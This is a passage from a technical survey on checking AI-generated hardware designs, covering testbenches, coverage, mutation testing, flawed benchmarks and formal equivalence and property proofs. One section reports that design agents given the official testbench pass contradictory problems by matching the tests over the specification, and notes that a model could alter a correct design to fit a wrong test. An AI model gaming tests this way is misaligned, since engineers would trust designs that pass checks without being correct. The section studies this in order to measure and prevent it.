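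A stricter language can rule out wrong widths. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write circuits in CktLean, a hardware language built on the proof assistant Lean, which rejects code that adds an 8-bit number to a 16-bit one. Software then translated the circuits into SystemVerilog. On CVDP, 40.5% of the designs passed simulation, fewer than when the model wrote SystemVerilog directly. The model may have done worse because it had rarely seen CktLean, but the result also suggests that widths were not the main problem. One design, for a stack, passed all of CktLean's checks but still turned on its "full" signal at the wrong time.

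Every design that ChipArc failed to repair in its main CVDP runs compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. The final design for one task, a circuit that rotates the phase of a signal, passed none of its 50 tests.

Training can also reduce these errors. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on correct solutions for small and medium state machines, then tested it on the largest group, which it had not trained on. Its share of correct designs rose from 4.5% to 34.3%.

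## What passing a simulation shows

Most published scores for generated designs come from simulation, where a design counts as correct if it passes a testbench. The strength of that evidence depends on which inputs the testbench applies and how it determines the expected outputs.

### How a testbench works

Here is the main part of a testbench for the four-word queue. In it, `tick` stands for a short routine that runs the clock for one cycle.

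```verilog
write = 0; read = 0;
reset = 1; tick; reset = 0;

for (i = 0; i < 4; i = i + 1) begin
  write = 1; data_in = 10 + i; tick;
end
write = 0;
if (!full) $display("FAIL: should be full");

for (i = 0; i < 4; i = i + 1) begin
  if (data_out != 10 + i) $display("FAIL: wrong word");
  read = 1; tick;
end
read = 0;
if (!empty) $display("FAIL: should be empty");
```

The test resets the queue, writes the numbers 10 to 13 and checks that "full" is on. It then reads the numbers back in order and checks that "empty" is on. Whoever writes the test has to pick the inputs by hand and write the expected outputs into the code.

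Larger testbenches usually automate both choosing the inputs and checking the outputs. *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that feeds the same inputs to a design and a trusted reference design, then compares their outputs. If the circuit has no registers, the program tries every combination of the control inputs, with random data for each. If it has registers, its outputs also depend on what happened earlier, so the program runs it for many clock ticks, once without resets and once with resets at random moments. The program also compares outputs between ticks, because some outputs react to an input before the next tick.

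Simulating every possible input sequence is impractical even for the queue. It has 11 input bits besides the clock, which gives 2,048 possible inputs at each tick and about 10^33 different sequences of ten ticks. At a billion sequences per second, simulating them all would take about 4 × 10^16 years. An engineer who believes that the data values don't matter can fix them and vary only the read and write requests. That leaves about a million sequences, which are easy to simulate, but the result then depends on the engineer being right about the data values.

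### Why running every line is not enough

Coverage measures how much of a design a test has exercised. Line coverage is the share of code lines that ran at least once. Toggle coverage is the share of the circuit's bits that switched both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0.

The test above runs every line of `queue4`, so its line coverage is 100%. Running it three times, each from a fresh reset, with words of all zeros, then all ones, then all zeros, would bring toggle coverage to 100% too. But `queue4` still miscounts when a write and a read arrive at the same tick. The test runs the line that adds one and the line that subtracts one, but never both at the same tick, so the queue passes.

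A longer test of the same kind wouldn't help. As long as reads and writes never share a tick, only one of the two lines can run at a time, and the faulty queue gives exactly the same outputs as a correct one. Trying both requests together on a full queue and on an empty one would also miss the bug. A full queue rejects the write and an empty queue rejects the read, so again only one line runs. To expose the bug, a test has to make both requests in the same tick while the queue holds one, two or three words.

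Random requests expose this bug quickly. If the testbench flips a coin for each request at every tick, the count goes wrong after seven or eight ticks on average. Engineers can also list the situations that a test must reach, such as "read and write together with two words in the queue", and have the simulator count how often each occurs. This method, called functional coverage, tracks only the situations that someone thought to list.

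Random inputs test a circuit poorly when some of its states can only be reached through a long, specific sequence. Huang and colleagues tried them on a 15-state circuit that detects one particular 15-bit pattern. Each state further along requires one more correct bit, so a random test reaches it about half as often as the one before. Their random test never entered the last four states. A test that took the transitions from the code and steered the circuit through them covered every transition.

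### The Pentium division bug

The division bug in Intel's Pentium, which cost the company $475 million, was much harder to trigger. The processor worked out each quotient a few bits at a time using a lookup table, and some of the table's entries were missing. Every division used the table, but only rare pairs of numbers led to the missing entries. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

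Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong. The chance that a billion random tests all miss such a fault is

(1 − 1/9,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ e^(−1/9) ≈ 0.89

The Pentium's faulty divider would pass a billion random tests about 89% of the time. A team would need to test about 27 billion random divisions to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. Each double-precision division took 33 clock cycles, so the tests would take about 890 billion cycles, nearly four times as many as Intel later simulated for the whole Pentium 4 before tape-out.

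Tests aimed at each entry of the table could have found the fault with far fewer divisions, but only if someone had first seen the table as a risk. The numbers people use also aren't random, so a low failure rate on random inputs is a poor guide to how soon a particular user will hit a fault. The mathematician Thomas Nicely ran into the bug in 1994 while adding up reciprocals of prime numbers.

### Wrong designs that passed

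Researchers can measure how often wrong designs pass simulation by rechecking the passing designs with a stricter method. In the formal comparison by Jin and colleagues mentioned earlier, 44.2% of the GPT-4-Turbo designs that passed simulation failed the formal check. The designs were answers to the 50 problems in the second version of RTLLM. Low line coverage can't explain much of this failure rate, because that version's testbenches run 96% of the reference designs' lines on average.

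Later papers apply the 44.2% figure more broadly than the evidence supports. Li and colleagues, for instance, give it for "LLM-generated designs" without naming the model, which dates from 2023. Jin and colleagues' own benchmark shows how much the rate depends on the model. Its testbenches run every line of the reference designs. Of GPT-4-Turbo's modules, 9.4% passed the testbenches but only 4.4% passed the formal comparison, so more than half of the modules that passed the testbenches differed from the reference. For o1-preview, both figures were 13.3%. The comparison also rejects a design for any difference from the reference, even one the specification allows, so 44.2% may overstate how many designs were wrong.

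In November 2026, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues took a more careful approach, starting with 448 designs that Kimi K3 had written in their repair loop and that had all passed CVDP's official tests. Only 216 had another version to compare against: the original code, the code before someone inserted a bug, or a second passing design for the same problem. The researchers used a formal tool to search for differences in the first 20 ticks after a reset. They then checked each difference against the specification and counted the design as wrong only if the specification allowed the input and defined the output.

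At least 31 of the 448 designs were wrong, or about 7%. The true number is probably higher, because more than half of the designs had no comparison and the search covered only 20 ticks. For many of the 216 that did have a comparison, the researchers could use the original code only to check that the model had left the rest of the design intact. Of the 71 comparisons that covered the whole behaviour and gave a definite answer, 21 (about 30%) showed that the design was wrong. Most of those tasks were bug fixes and code improvements, so the 30% doesn't apply to new designs.

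Some of the errors were not subtle. One attempted bug fix left the bug in place, so a circuit that receives network packets flagged every valid packet as an error. A small processor failed on every store instruction that had a particular bit set in its address offset. A stopwatch had passed by luck. CVDP picks some test inputs at random and runs each test program once, and when the researchers ran the stopwatch's test program with 40 random seeds, the stopwatch failed 21 times.

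They also turned the errors they had found into new tests, which rejected 22 of the 31 wrong designs. None of the new tests lasts more than 39 ticks, so most of these errors were easy to expose once someone knew where to look. Exposing the error in one of the remaining nine designs would have taken about 90,000 ticks. With the new tests, the loop's score on tasks inside public projects fell from 73 of 75 to 64. On the 92 tasks of the main comparison, its score fell by little more than one on average, and the ranking of the three systems stayed the same.

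### Testing the tests

Engineers can also measure a testbench directly through mutation testing, in which they plant faults in a correct design and count how many the testbench catches. A typical fault changes a "less than" to a "less than or equal", inverts an output or removes an assignment.

In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) planted 775 faults in 46 of RTLLM's 50 reference designs. The median testbench caught 74% of the faults in its design. Thirteen testbenches caught every fault, and the other 33 fell below 95%, the level Bhadra had set for a good testbench. Designs with more places to plant a fault had weaker testbenches, with a median of 61% in the third of designs with the most planted faults. Together, the testbenches caught 57% of the 775 faults.

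Three testbenches detected no faults. One was for an 8-bit adder, and it missed a fault that inverted the sum even though the simulator ran the line that computes the sum. Line coverage can also mislead because running a faulty line reveals the error only if the wrong value reaches an output and the testbench compares that output with the right answer.

Bhadra's rates may be somewhat too low, because some planted faults don't change what a circuit does, for example when they alter a case that can never occur, and no test can catch those. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues used a formal check to remove such faults before testing the testbenches of two other benchmarks, CVDP and ChipBench. CVDP's tests caught 74% of the remaining faults and ChipBench's caught 93%. In CVDP, tests held their inputs steady for several ticks, tried only one configuration of the circuit, or drew too few random samples.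 Some detected a wrong output but only wrote it to a log. Six test programs could not fail, including one that compared its Python model with itself.

Good testbenches are hard to write, even for someone watching for weak ones. Bhadra built a set of 60 problems, partly with AI assistants, and required every testbench to catch 95% of the planted faults. At first all 60 seemed to meet this requirement. He then found that his program had wrongly excluded some faults as harmless and had counted faults as caught when they stopped the code from compiling. After he corrected both errors, 46 met the requirement.

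### Tests that are wrong

A testbench can also reject a correct design. Li and colleagues found 26 problems in VerilogEval, RTLLM and ChipBench whose defects affect the result. They sorted them into three groups:

- In nine contradictory problems, the specification asks for one behaviour and the testbench expects another. For our queue, this would be a specification that tells a full queue to refuse a new word and a testbench that expects it to overwrite the oldest.
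- Nine unreliable problems have faulty testbenches. Some of these reject even the reference design, or give results that depend on the order in which the simulator happens to process events.
- In eight ambiguous problems, the specification leaves something open or describes it inconsistently, but the testbench accepts only one reading.

Other researchers found some of the same defects. Bhadra found that RTLLM's reference design for a divider fails its own testbench because it gets 123 divided by 123 wrong. In *TuRTLe* (2025), Garcia-Gasulla, Albertí-Binimelis and colleagues corrected four of RTLLM's reference designs and left out two problems. Huang and colleagues found that in VerilogEval, the code that changes the inputs and the code that compares the outputs start at the same clock tick in no fixed order, so the testbench may compare a design's new output with the reference's old one.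 A delay of one time unit fixes this. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) lists six designs that fail their tests despite behaving the same as the reference, again because of how the simulator orders events or handles starting values.

It isn't always clear whether the design or the problem is at fault. One RTLLM circuit has to signal when its input goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. In *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*, Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2026) found that designs from two models gave the signal one tick late. They call this a misreading because the specification includes an example with the correct timing, but Li and colleagues list the same problem as ambiguous.

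Flawed problems can make a model look worse than it is, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL-BenchMT*, point out. But they can also show whether a system follows the specification or the tests. In a contradictory problem, a design that does what the specification asks will fail, so a system that passes has departed from the specification. Li and colleagues compared systems that could use the official testbench while they worked with systems that could not. MAGE and ACE-RTL are agents that revise a design after failed tests. With Gemini 4 Argon as the model, the numbers of problems passed were:

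| System | Official testbench | Contradictory (9) | Unreliable (9) | Ambiguous (8) | Sound problems (210) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | hidden | 1 | 5 | 5 | 200 |
| MAGE | hidden | 1 | 5 | 5 | 202 |
| MAGE | available | 8 | 8 | 7 | 210 |
| ACE-RTL | available | 8 | 6 | 7 | 210 |

The two rows for MAGE make the clearest comparison. When MAGE had to write its own tests, it passed one of the nine contradictory problems. With feedback from the official testbench it passed eight, which it could only do by building something other than what the specification described. A system that keeps changing a design until the tests pass will match the tests wherever they conflict with the specification, even without any intention to cheat.

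The same feedback also raised MAGE's score on the sound problems from 202 to a perfect 210. Some of those eight designs may be properly repaired, and others may work only on the inputs in the testbench. Engineers can't tell them apart by the score, so there is good reason to withhold some tests from any system that revises its own designs.

### When one model writes the design and the tests

A new design usually has no reference to compare with, so the expected outputs must come from another source. If the model that wrote the design also writes the tests, both can contain the same misreading of the specification, in which case the design will pass.

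Tests catch more design errors when they are written independently of the design. If the designer misreads a clause one time in ten, and someone else writes the tests and independently misreads it just as often, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. Even then, they may misread it in different ways, and the test will fail. If the tests are based on the designer's misreading, a wrong design can pass as often as one time in ten.

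A correct design can also fail because its tests are wrong. In *VHDLSuite*, Shen, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe a case from their work translating benchmark problems into VHDL, another hardware language. A model wrote both a 64-bit counter and its testbench. The counter starts with all bits at 0 and shifts in one 1 at each tick, so after 20 ticks its top 20 bits should be 1. The first version did this correctly but failed the test, because the testbench checked some outputs at the wrong tick and the model had also miscalculated the expected value. Fixing the testbench took three revisions, and the counter's logic never changed.

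That was a false alarm, but the failure was at least visible. When the design and the test share a misreading, no failure appears. The case also shows a risk for systems that can edit both files. A mismatch between a design and a test doesn't reveal which one is wrong, as Huang and colleagues note about model-written references. A model could have changed the correct counter to match the wrong value, and the test would also have passed.

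Tests that a model writes are also often weaker. Huang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to produce 3,046 variants of VerilogEval's reference designs, about half of them deliberately wrong. They then had the same model write testbenches. These testbenches passed 193 wrong designs that the researchers' program caught by comparing each design with the reference.

Kong and colleagues have a model write the tests from the specification without seeing the design. This stops the tests from copying a mistake in the code, but a model that misreads a sentence of the specification when it writes the design may well misread it again when it writes the tests. Expected outputs from a source the model didn't write give better protection. Krishna and colleagues' agent could compare its processor's outputs with those of Spike, an existing simulator.

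## What a formal proof shows

A formal tool covers every possible input at once by translating the design into a logical formula and passing it to a solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Solvers are used in equivalence checking, which compares two designs, and in property checking, which compares a design with a rule.

### Comparing two designs

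An equivalence checker joins the two designs into a single circuit, which engineers call a miter. The miter sends the same inputs to both designs and compares their outputs. Liu, Zhou and Jiang (2026), in *VERI-SURE*, write the comparison as a formula e(x), which is true for an input x if at least one output of the design differs from the same output of the reference:

e(x) = (y₁ ≠ y₁′) or (y₂ ≠ y₂′) or …

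The solver searches for a counterexample, an x that makes e(x) true. If it proves that none exists, the two designs produce the same output for every input.

This is enough for circuits without registers. For designs with registers, the simplest method is to pair each register with its counterpart in the other design and treat the stored values as extra inputs. The solver then only has to consider one clock tick. Engineers call this combinational equivalence checking, and it can be too strict. Suppose one version of the four-word queue computes "full" as `count == 4`, and another uses the top bit of the count. The top bit is on for 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the check reports a difference at 5. But after a reset the count never reaches 5, so the two queues behave identically.

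The method also fails when registers don't correspond. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, 2014) describes how Intel's graphics engineers moved logic from one side of a register to the other to shorten a slow path. The outputs stayed the same, but the register held a different value. Such changes require sequential equivalence checking, which compares the designs over sequences of ticks and takes more computation. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), in which language models rewrite gates as readable code, uses combinational checks for most pieces and sequential ones where necessary. The two final sequential proofs together took 2 seconds in the median case and 251 seconds in the slowest, and they limited how large the designs could be.

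Equivalence checking needs a reference, which new designs often lack. *NoTB* (2026) instead compares designs from four unrelated language models with each other. Simulation was unreliable for this comparison. When all four designs agreed, they were right between 43% and 84% of the time, depending on which model had written the testbench. A formal check doesn't depend on a testbench, but all four models may still misread the specification in the same way.

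### Checking a rule

Property checking needs no second design. Engineers write an assertion, and the tool searches for a sequence of inputs that violates it. For example, a tool can prove that the count in `queue4` never exceeds four. This is true even though the queue miscounts simultaneous reads and writes, because that bug only ever makes the count too low. An assertion that does catch the bug is

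```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
  write && read && !full && !empty |=> count == $past(count));
```

The symbol `|=>` means "then, at the next tick", and `$past(count)` is the count one tick earlier. The phrase `disable iff (reset)` suspends the rule during a reset. The rule means that if a write and a read happen at the same tick, and the queue is neither full nor empty, the count must stay the same. Without the last two conditions, the tool would report a fault in a correct queue. For example, a full queue refuses the write but accepts the read, so its count should drop from 4 to 3.

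For `queue4`, the tool finds a counterexample that lasts three ticks:

| Tick | Request | Count before | Count after | Words held after | "Empty" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reset | any | 0 | 0 | on |
| 2 | write | 0 | 1 | 1 | off |
| 3 | write and read | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |

At the third tick, only the last assignment to the count takes effect, so the count drops from 1 to 0 and "empty" turns on while a word remains.

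The count then stays one too low until the next reset or another simultaneous read and write makes it worse. If the queue fills up, it holds four words but its count is 3, so it accepts a fifth and overwrites the oldest. To fix the bug, an engineer can delete the two lines that change the count and put a single assignment in their place:

```verilog
count <= count + (write && !full) - (read && !empty);
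```

Each condition in parentheses counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so an accepted write and an accepted read now cancel out.

Someone still has to choose the right rules. *Will AI mess my RTL?* (Homs, Palomar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model writes assertions about an existing design. The method keeps the assertions that a formal tool proves and checks them again after an AI system changes the code. This can reveal unwanted changes, but it treats the existing design as correct. If an engineer used it on the unrepaired `queue4`, the proved assertions might include a rule that a simultaneous read and write lowers the count by one, and the repaired queue would then fail the check.

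### Bounded search and induction

To search over several ticks, a tool makes one copy of the circuit's logic for each tick and feeds the register values from each copy into the next. Bounded model checking does this for a fixed number of ticks. If it finds no violation in 20 ticks, it has proved that the rule holds for the first 20 ticks after the start, whatever the inputs.

A method called k-induction can prove that a rule holds forever. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, describe how it works, and it has two parts:

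- **Base case:** starting from a reset, the rule holds in the first k states.
- **Step:** if the rule holds in any k states in a row, it also holds in the next one.

Write I(s) if the circuit can start in state s, T(s, s′) if one tick can take it from s to s′, and P(s) if the rule holds in s. The solver then has to prove

I(s₁) and T(s₁, s₂) and … and T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ⟹ P(s₁) and … and P(sₖ)

P(s₁) and … and P(sₖ) and T(s₁, s₂) and … and T(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) ⟹ P(sₖ₊₁)

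The base case covers the first k states, and the step then extends the result to one state after another without end.

k = 1 is enough to prove the rule that the count never exceeds 4. The base case holds because the count is 0 after a reset. For the inductive step, if the count is at most 4, it is still at most 4 afterwards, because it rises only when the queue accepts a write, and the queue rejects writes when the count is 4.

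Other true rules are harder to prove. For example, in the repaired queue, the two pointers are always equal when the count is 0. But the step can start from any state in which the rule holds, including states the queue never reaches. Suppose the write pointer is 3, the read pointer is 0 and the count is 1. The rule holds because the count isn't 0. After one read, the count is 0 and the pointers are 3 and 1, so the step fails. YosysHQ's *Formal extensions to Verilog* explains that its tool may then return "unknown", which means it has found neither a proof nor a bug.

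A larger k barely helps here, because simultaneous reads and writes can keep the count at 1 for any number of ticks before the final read. Sheeran and colleagues add the condition that no state in the sequence may repeat. A circuit has finitely many states, so with this condition some k always settles the question. But the words stored in the queue can change at every tick, so a sequence without repeats can run for billions of ticks.

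Engineers usually solve this with a helper rule. A suitable one in YosysHQ's queue tutorial requires the count to match the distance between the pointers. For the repaired queue, this rule passes the step with k = 1 and rules out the impossible starting state. Zheng and colleagues describe several systems in which language models propose helper rules and formal tools check them. A bad proposal wastes time, but it can't lead the tool to prove a false rule as long as the tool has to prove the helper too.

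### Why large designs defeat the solvers

A circuit has a fixed number of registers, so it has a finite number of states. In principle, a program can always determine whether the circuit obeys the rule by checking every state the circuit can reach. No such method exists for software in general, because software can keep using more memory.

The trouble is the number of possible states, which doubles with every extra bit a design stores. The four-word queue stores 39 bits, so it has 2^39 possible states, or about 550 billion. A processor with 32 registers of 32 bits has more than 10^308 states in those registers alone.

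Solvers reason about many states at once, so they can often handle designs far too large to explore state by state, but it is hard to predict when they will succeed. *EvolveGen* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) found that most problems in a standard collection for hardware model checkers were either solvable in under 100 seconds or still unsolved after an hour. Large arithmetic circuits are especially difficult, and checks on them often cover only a bounded number of clock ticks.

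The usual remedy is to divide the problem. KiranKumar and colleagues proved separately that each of the largest blocks in a design was equivalent to its counterpart, then left out the contents of those blocks when comparing the whole designs. They also compared new arithmetic units with versions that Intel had already proved correct. That comparison took less than an hour on one machine, whereas proving every operation from scratch had taken three to five days. *RTLREX* (2026) divides a comparison further. It first proves that signals inside the two designs match, then uses those matches to prove that the outputs match.

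AI agents can now split an equivalence proof into smaller steps for designs that commercial equivalence checkers cannot handle. In *QiMeng-TheoremV* (2026), Cao, Li and colleagues use the proof assistant Lean to prove that hardware matches a reference model. One example is a floating-point divider that computes a quotient over many clock ticks, while its C reference uses a single division. The agents wrote two intermediate models. One describes the hardware's method using ordinary integers, and the other specifies the result that the floating-point standard requires. The agents first ran the models on random inputs to discard faulty ones quickly, then proved each neighbouring pair equivalent, from the hardware to the C reference.

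Cao and colleagues proved floating-point and matrix units from manufactured chips correct in this way. They also compared PicoRV32, an open-source processor, with the official specification of its instruction set and found that one instruction, FENCE, violated it.

### Generated arithmetic checked against C

Equivalence checking can also guide a language model while it writes a design. In *FormalRTL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 a written specification and a reference model in C. Chip companies often write such models anyway, to work out what a circuit should compute. The system splits the C program into its functions, and the agents write a Verilog module for each one, starting with functions that don't depend on others. An equivalence checker compares each module with its C function. When the two differ, the agents use the counterexample to patch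 the module, up to 20 times.

Li, Zhao and colleagues ran each of 23 modules 20 times. Between 5% and 95% of first attempts passed, depending on the module. After repairs, 15 modules passed in every run and the other eight passed in 70% to 95% of runs. Registers made the task harder. An adder for HiFloat8, an 8-bit number format for AI chips, passed in every run without registers but in only 70% of runs with them. When the agents worked without the counterexamples, the success rate on one module dropped from 95% to 55%.

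The largest design, a 16-bit floating-point adder, has about 1,130 lines. Its top module passed in every run, but that module has only 46 lines, and the agents wrote it after its parts had passed. Two of those parts succeeded in 85% and 95% of runs. Multiplying the rates, as Li, Zhao and colleagues do for whole designs, gives a success rate of at most 81% for the adder. The agents still did far better than the comparison system, which used the same checker but had to write the adder as a whole and never succeeded.

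The approved designs were larger and slower than engineers' versions:

| Circuit | Version | Area (μm²) | Delay (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiFloat8 multiplier | FormalRTL | 1,015 | 3.29 |
| HiFloat8 multiplier | engineer | 743 | 1.78 |
| 16-bit multiplier | FormalRTL | 1,629 | 3.54 |
| 16-bit multiplier | engineer | 1,343 | 2.50 |

The generated multipliers took up 37% and 21% more area, and their delays were 85% and 42% longer. The equivalence check covers only the results of a calculation, so agents can pass it without making a circuit small or fast. Engineers could use the generated version as a starting point and check each improvement against it.

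These results apply to arithmetic, for which a C function makes a natural specification. Li, Zhao and colleagues left complex control logic for later work. The proofs also depend on the C models being correct, and the researchers wrote the HiFloat8 models by hand. Getting a formal specification when no C model exists is a separate problem.

### A repair loop that demanded full proofs

In *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, Tran (2026) built a repair loop and tested it on six small designs, each with one deliberately inserted bug. GPT-4o received the design and a written specification, and wrote rules for the design to satisfy. A formal tool checked the rules, and the model used any counterexample to repair the design. A repair counted only if the tool proved every rule by k-induction and showed that each situation the model had listed could occur. Tran allowed ten rounds per run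 and planned five runs per design.

The loop reliably repaired only one of the six designs, an arithmetic unit that computed "and" where it should have computed "or". It fixed this unit in every run, in about 17 seconds, by changing one character. The unit has no registers, so its outputs depend only on its current inputs and the proof didn't really need induction over time.

The other five designs failed in every valid run, for different reasons:

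- The repaired counter was in fact correct, and the tool proved all its rules. But the model had also asked for an example in which the counter reaches 255, which takes at least 256 ticks, and the tool stopped searching before then.
- The specification of the arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between requesters, asked it to take turns. This requires memory, but the design had no registers, so no repair could satisfy the rules.
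- GPT-4o couldn't repair the serial transmitter or the queue, whose bugs involved behaviour over several ticks.
- The last design, a bus interface, had many rules at once, and a change that satisfied one could break another.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the last three failures are weak evidence of what newer models can repair. The first two depend less on the model's skill at writing Verilog. A better model could still run into them if the tool's search is too short or the specification contradicts the design's interface.

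### What a proof leaves open

A bounded result covers only the ticks that were searched. YosysHQ's tool searches 20 ticks by default, but a queue with 100 slots takes at least 100 ticks to fill, so the search would never reach a full queue. Ghorab and colleagues used a limit of 30 in their equivalence checks and warn that these may miss bugs that take longer to appear. Raising the limit takes much more computing time, and one of the wrong CVDP designs described earlier needed about 90,000 ticks to show its error.

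A rule can also hold because its trigger never occurs. Suppose an engineer tells the tool to assume that nobody reads and writes at the same tick:

```verilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) !(write && read));
```

The tool will now prove that the original, faulty `queue4` satisfies the assertion about simultaneous requests. The proof is valid but useless, because the assumption excludes every case that the assertion is about. Engineers call this a vacuous result. They can guard against it with a cover statement, which makes the tool look for an example in which the trigger occurs. A cover statement can also fail on a correct design if the search is too short, as Tran's counter shows.

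Some assumptions are necessary because, as KiranKumar and colleagues found, a tool may otherwise report problems for inputs that never occur in use. If the block that controls the queue never reads and writes at once, the assumption is true and `queue4` will work there. But if another team uses the queue with a different block, the proof no longer applies and words may get lost. The team can reduce this risk by turning the assumption into an assertion about the new block and checking it.

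Proofs about RTL also leave out physical timing, because they assume that every signal settles before the next clock tick. The engineer's HiFloat8 multiplier and FormalRTL's both pass the same equivalence check. At 500 megahertz, clock ticks are 2 nanoseconds apart. The engineer's multiplier has a delay of 1.78 nanoseconds, so it could finish in time. FormalRTL's would need 3.29 nanoseconds, and the next register could store a wrong result. Engineers use separate timing analysis to find such problems.

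Signals that cross from one clock to another cause a related problem. A register may sample a signal just as it changes, and its output can then hover between 0 and 1 for a while. Even if each bit settles, the bits of a number may arrive at different ticks. When the queue's count goes from 3 to 4, its bits change from 011 to 100. A circuit on another clock that reads the count at that moment might get 000 and treat the queue as empty. A proof that assumes a single clock will not reveal this. Engineers use special circuits for these crossings, often with a code in which only one bit changes at a time, and check them with separate tools.

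Finally, the checker may have bugs. Tran first kept his assertions in a separate file and attached them to the design with a Verilog command called `bind`. His version of Yosys, the open-source program that reads the design for the checker, silently dropped them. With no rules left to check, the checker reported a pass for any design, including one with a known bug. Tran confirmed this by putting the same assertions directly in the faulty design, where the checker then found a counterexample.

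Engineers can confirm a counterexample by running it in a simulator, but a proof is harder to confirm. Some tools therefore produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate and usually simpler program can check. Froleyks and colleagues described in 2025 how the hardware model checking competition introduced certificates (cited in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, 2026). Zheng and colleagues describe IC3-Evolve, which uses a language model to rewrite parts of a model checker and accepts a change only if the new version's proofs come with valid certificates and its counterexamples can be replayed. Lean similarly checks the proofs of Cao and colleagues with a small core program. That program doesn't check whether the Verilog was translated accurately into Lean, so a translation error could still lead to a valid proof about the wrong circuit.

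## Turning a written specification into a formal one

Before a formal tool can check a design, somebody has to translate the prose specification into formal rules. No program can prove that this translation matches what people meant.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) deals with programs that configure computers. It treats a user's intention as the set of programs the user would accept. A formal specification also defines a set of programs, and a checker can determine whether a given program belongs to it. No checker can determine whether the program belongs to the user's set, because only the user knows what is in it. Users leave out details, so the specification usually allows programs they would reject, and a program can pass the check and still be wrong. Councilman and colleagues conclude that, whatever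 the method, only the user can confirm that the specification matches their intention.

The same is true of circuits. As models write designs faster and solvers check them better, more of the judgement left to engineers goes into choosing the rules the designs must satisfy.

### A full queue with a read and a write at once

Suppose the description of the four-word queue includes the sentence "a write to a full queue is ignored". The queue holds four words, and a read and a write request arrive at the same tick. One engineer may take "full" to mean full before the tick, so the queue refuses the new word. Another may reason that the read frees a place, so the queue accepts it. Each reading makes a short assertion:

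```verilog
// Refuse the write: three words remain
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
  full && write && read |=> !full);

// Accept the write: the queue still holds four words
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
  full && write && read |=> full);
```

No queue that can receive all these requests satisfies both versions. The repaired `queue4` satisfies the refusing version, because it accepts a write only if `!full` is true. Replacing that condition with `!full || read` wherever it appears would produce a queue that satisfies the accepting version. Both designs are sensible. The accepting queue can take in a word and pass one on at every tick even when it is full, while the refusing queue makes the sender try again.

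Gaps like this occur even in short exercises. Wang and colleagues traced the flawed benchmark problems in *RTL-BenchMT* mainly to ambiguous descriptions, including some diagrams.

### Assertions that models draft

Language models can write large numbers of assertions from prose. In *Modular End-to-End Pipeline for Formal Property Verification using Large Language Models*, Müller, Jha and colleagues did this with the documentation of two blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. A model splits the documents into pieces, restates each as a property and writes the assertions. It receives the names of the design's signals but not its logic, so it can't simply copy what the design does.

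GPT-5 mini wrote 222 assertions for a timer. About two thirds had valid syntax, and half of those held on the design. It wrote 230 assertions for a pattern generator. Only 24% had valid syntax, but 95% of those held.

These pass rates are hard to interpret because they measure whether an assertion agrees with the design. An assertion can fail because it mistranslates the specification or because the design has a bug, and even a trivial assertion can pass.

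The quality of the specification's prose matters too. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) describes a test with a deliberately ambiguous version of a specification. The resulting assertions used signal names completely different from those in the design, and one signal was new.

### Translating back and rebuilding

One way to check a formal specification is to translate it back into prose and compare the result with the original. In Li and colleagues' method, a formal tool first checks that the clauses don't contradict each other and that they constrain every output and register. A language model then makes the comparison. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a system that writes several candidate formulas for a requirement, translates each one back, and turns the differences into questions for the user.

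Back-translation can catch a dropped condition or a reversed signal. It does less well when the original sentence is unclear. A model could translate the assertion that the queue refuses the write back as "a write to a full queue is ignored". That would match the original sentence word for word, even if the customer wanted the queue to accept the write.

A stricter way to check a description is to rebuild the design from it. *SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with existing code that lacks a good specification. A model writes a description of the code, and a separate call to the same model writes new code from the description alone. An equivalence checker compares the new code with the original. If they differ, the model that writes the description receives the counterexample and can revise its description up to twice.

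In one case, the original design counted from 0 to 999 and had a synchronous reset, but the model described the reset as asynchronous. The rebuilt counter went to 0 while the original still showed 10. The model used this mismatch to find and correct the error in its description.

Chang and colleagues scored the descriptions by having GPT-5 Codex write code from them and running the benchmark's tests on that code. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the pass rate on VerilogEval rose from 86.5% to 94.0%. Full feedback gave the best score in nine of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The method produces false alarms, since the model may fail to rebuild a design from a good description.

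A successful rebuild shows that the description determines the design's behaviour, at least for the model that read it, but not that the behaviour is what anyone wanted. If Chang and colleagues' system started from the unrepaired `queue4`, an accurate description would include the miscount, and the rebuilt design would pass the equivalence check. The method is therefore useful for documenting old designs but not for finding their bugs.

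Wu and colleagues used a similar check to filter the state machines in their benchmark. A model reconstructed each machine from its English description, and a solver compared the two versions. Of the 1,411 machines that reached this check, 1,085 passed. The pass rate fell from 95.7% in the group with the smallest machines to 62.4% in the group with the largest. The researchers also read 20 of the accepted descriptions and found no problems. By the 3/n rule from earlier, the error rate could still be as high as about 15%.

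### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

If a sentence in a specification has two readings, designs written from it may well differ. Li and colleagues asked their system to list the behaviours that a specification left open and to write five varied designs. On every benchmark problem they had classed as ambiguous, at least two of the five designs behaved differently from each other, even though each provably met its contract.

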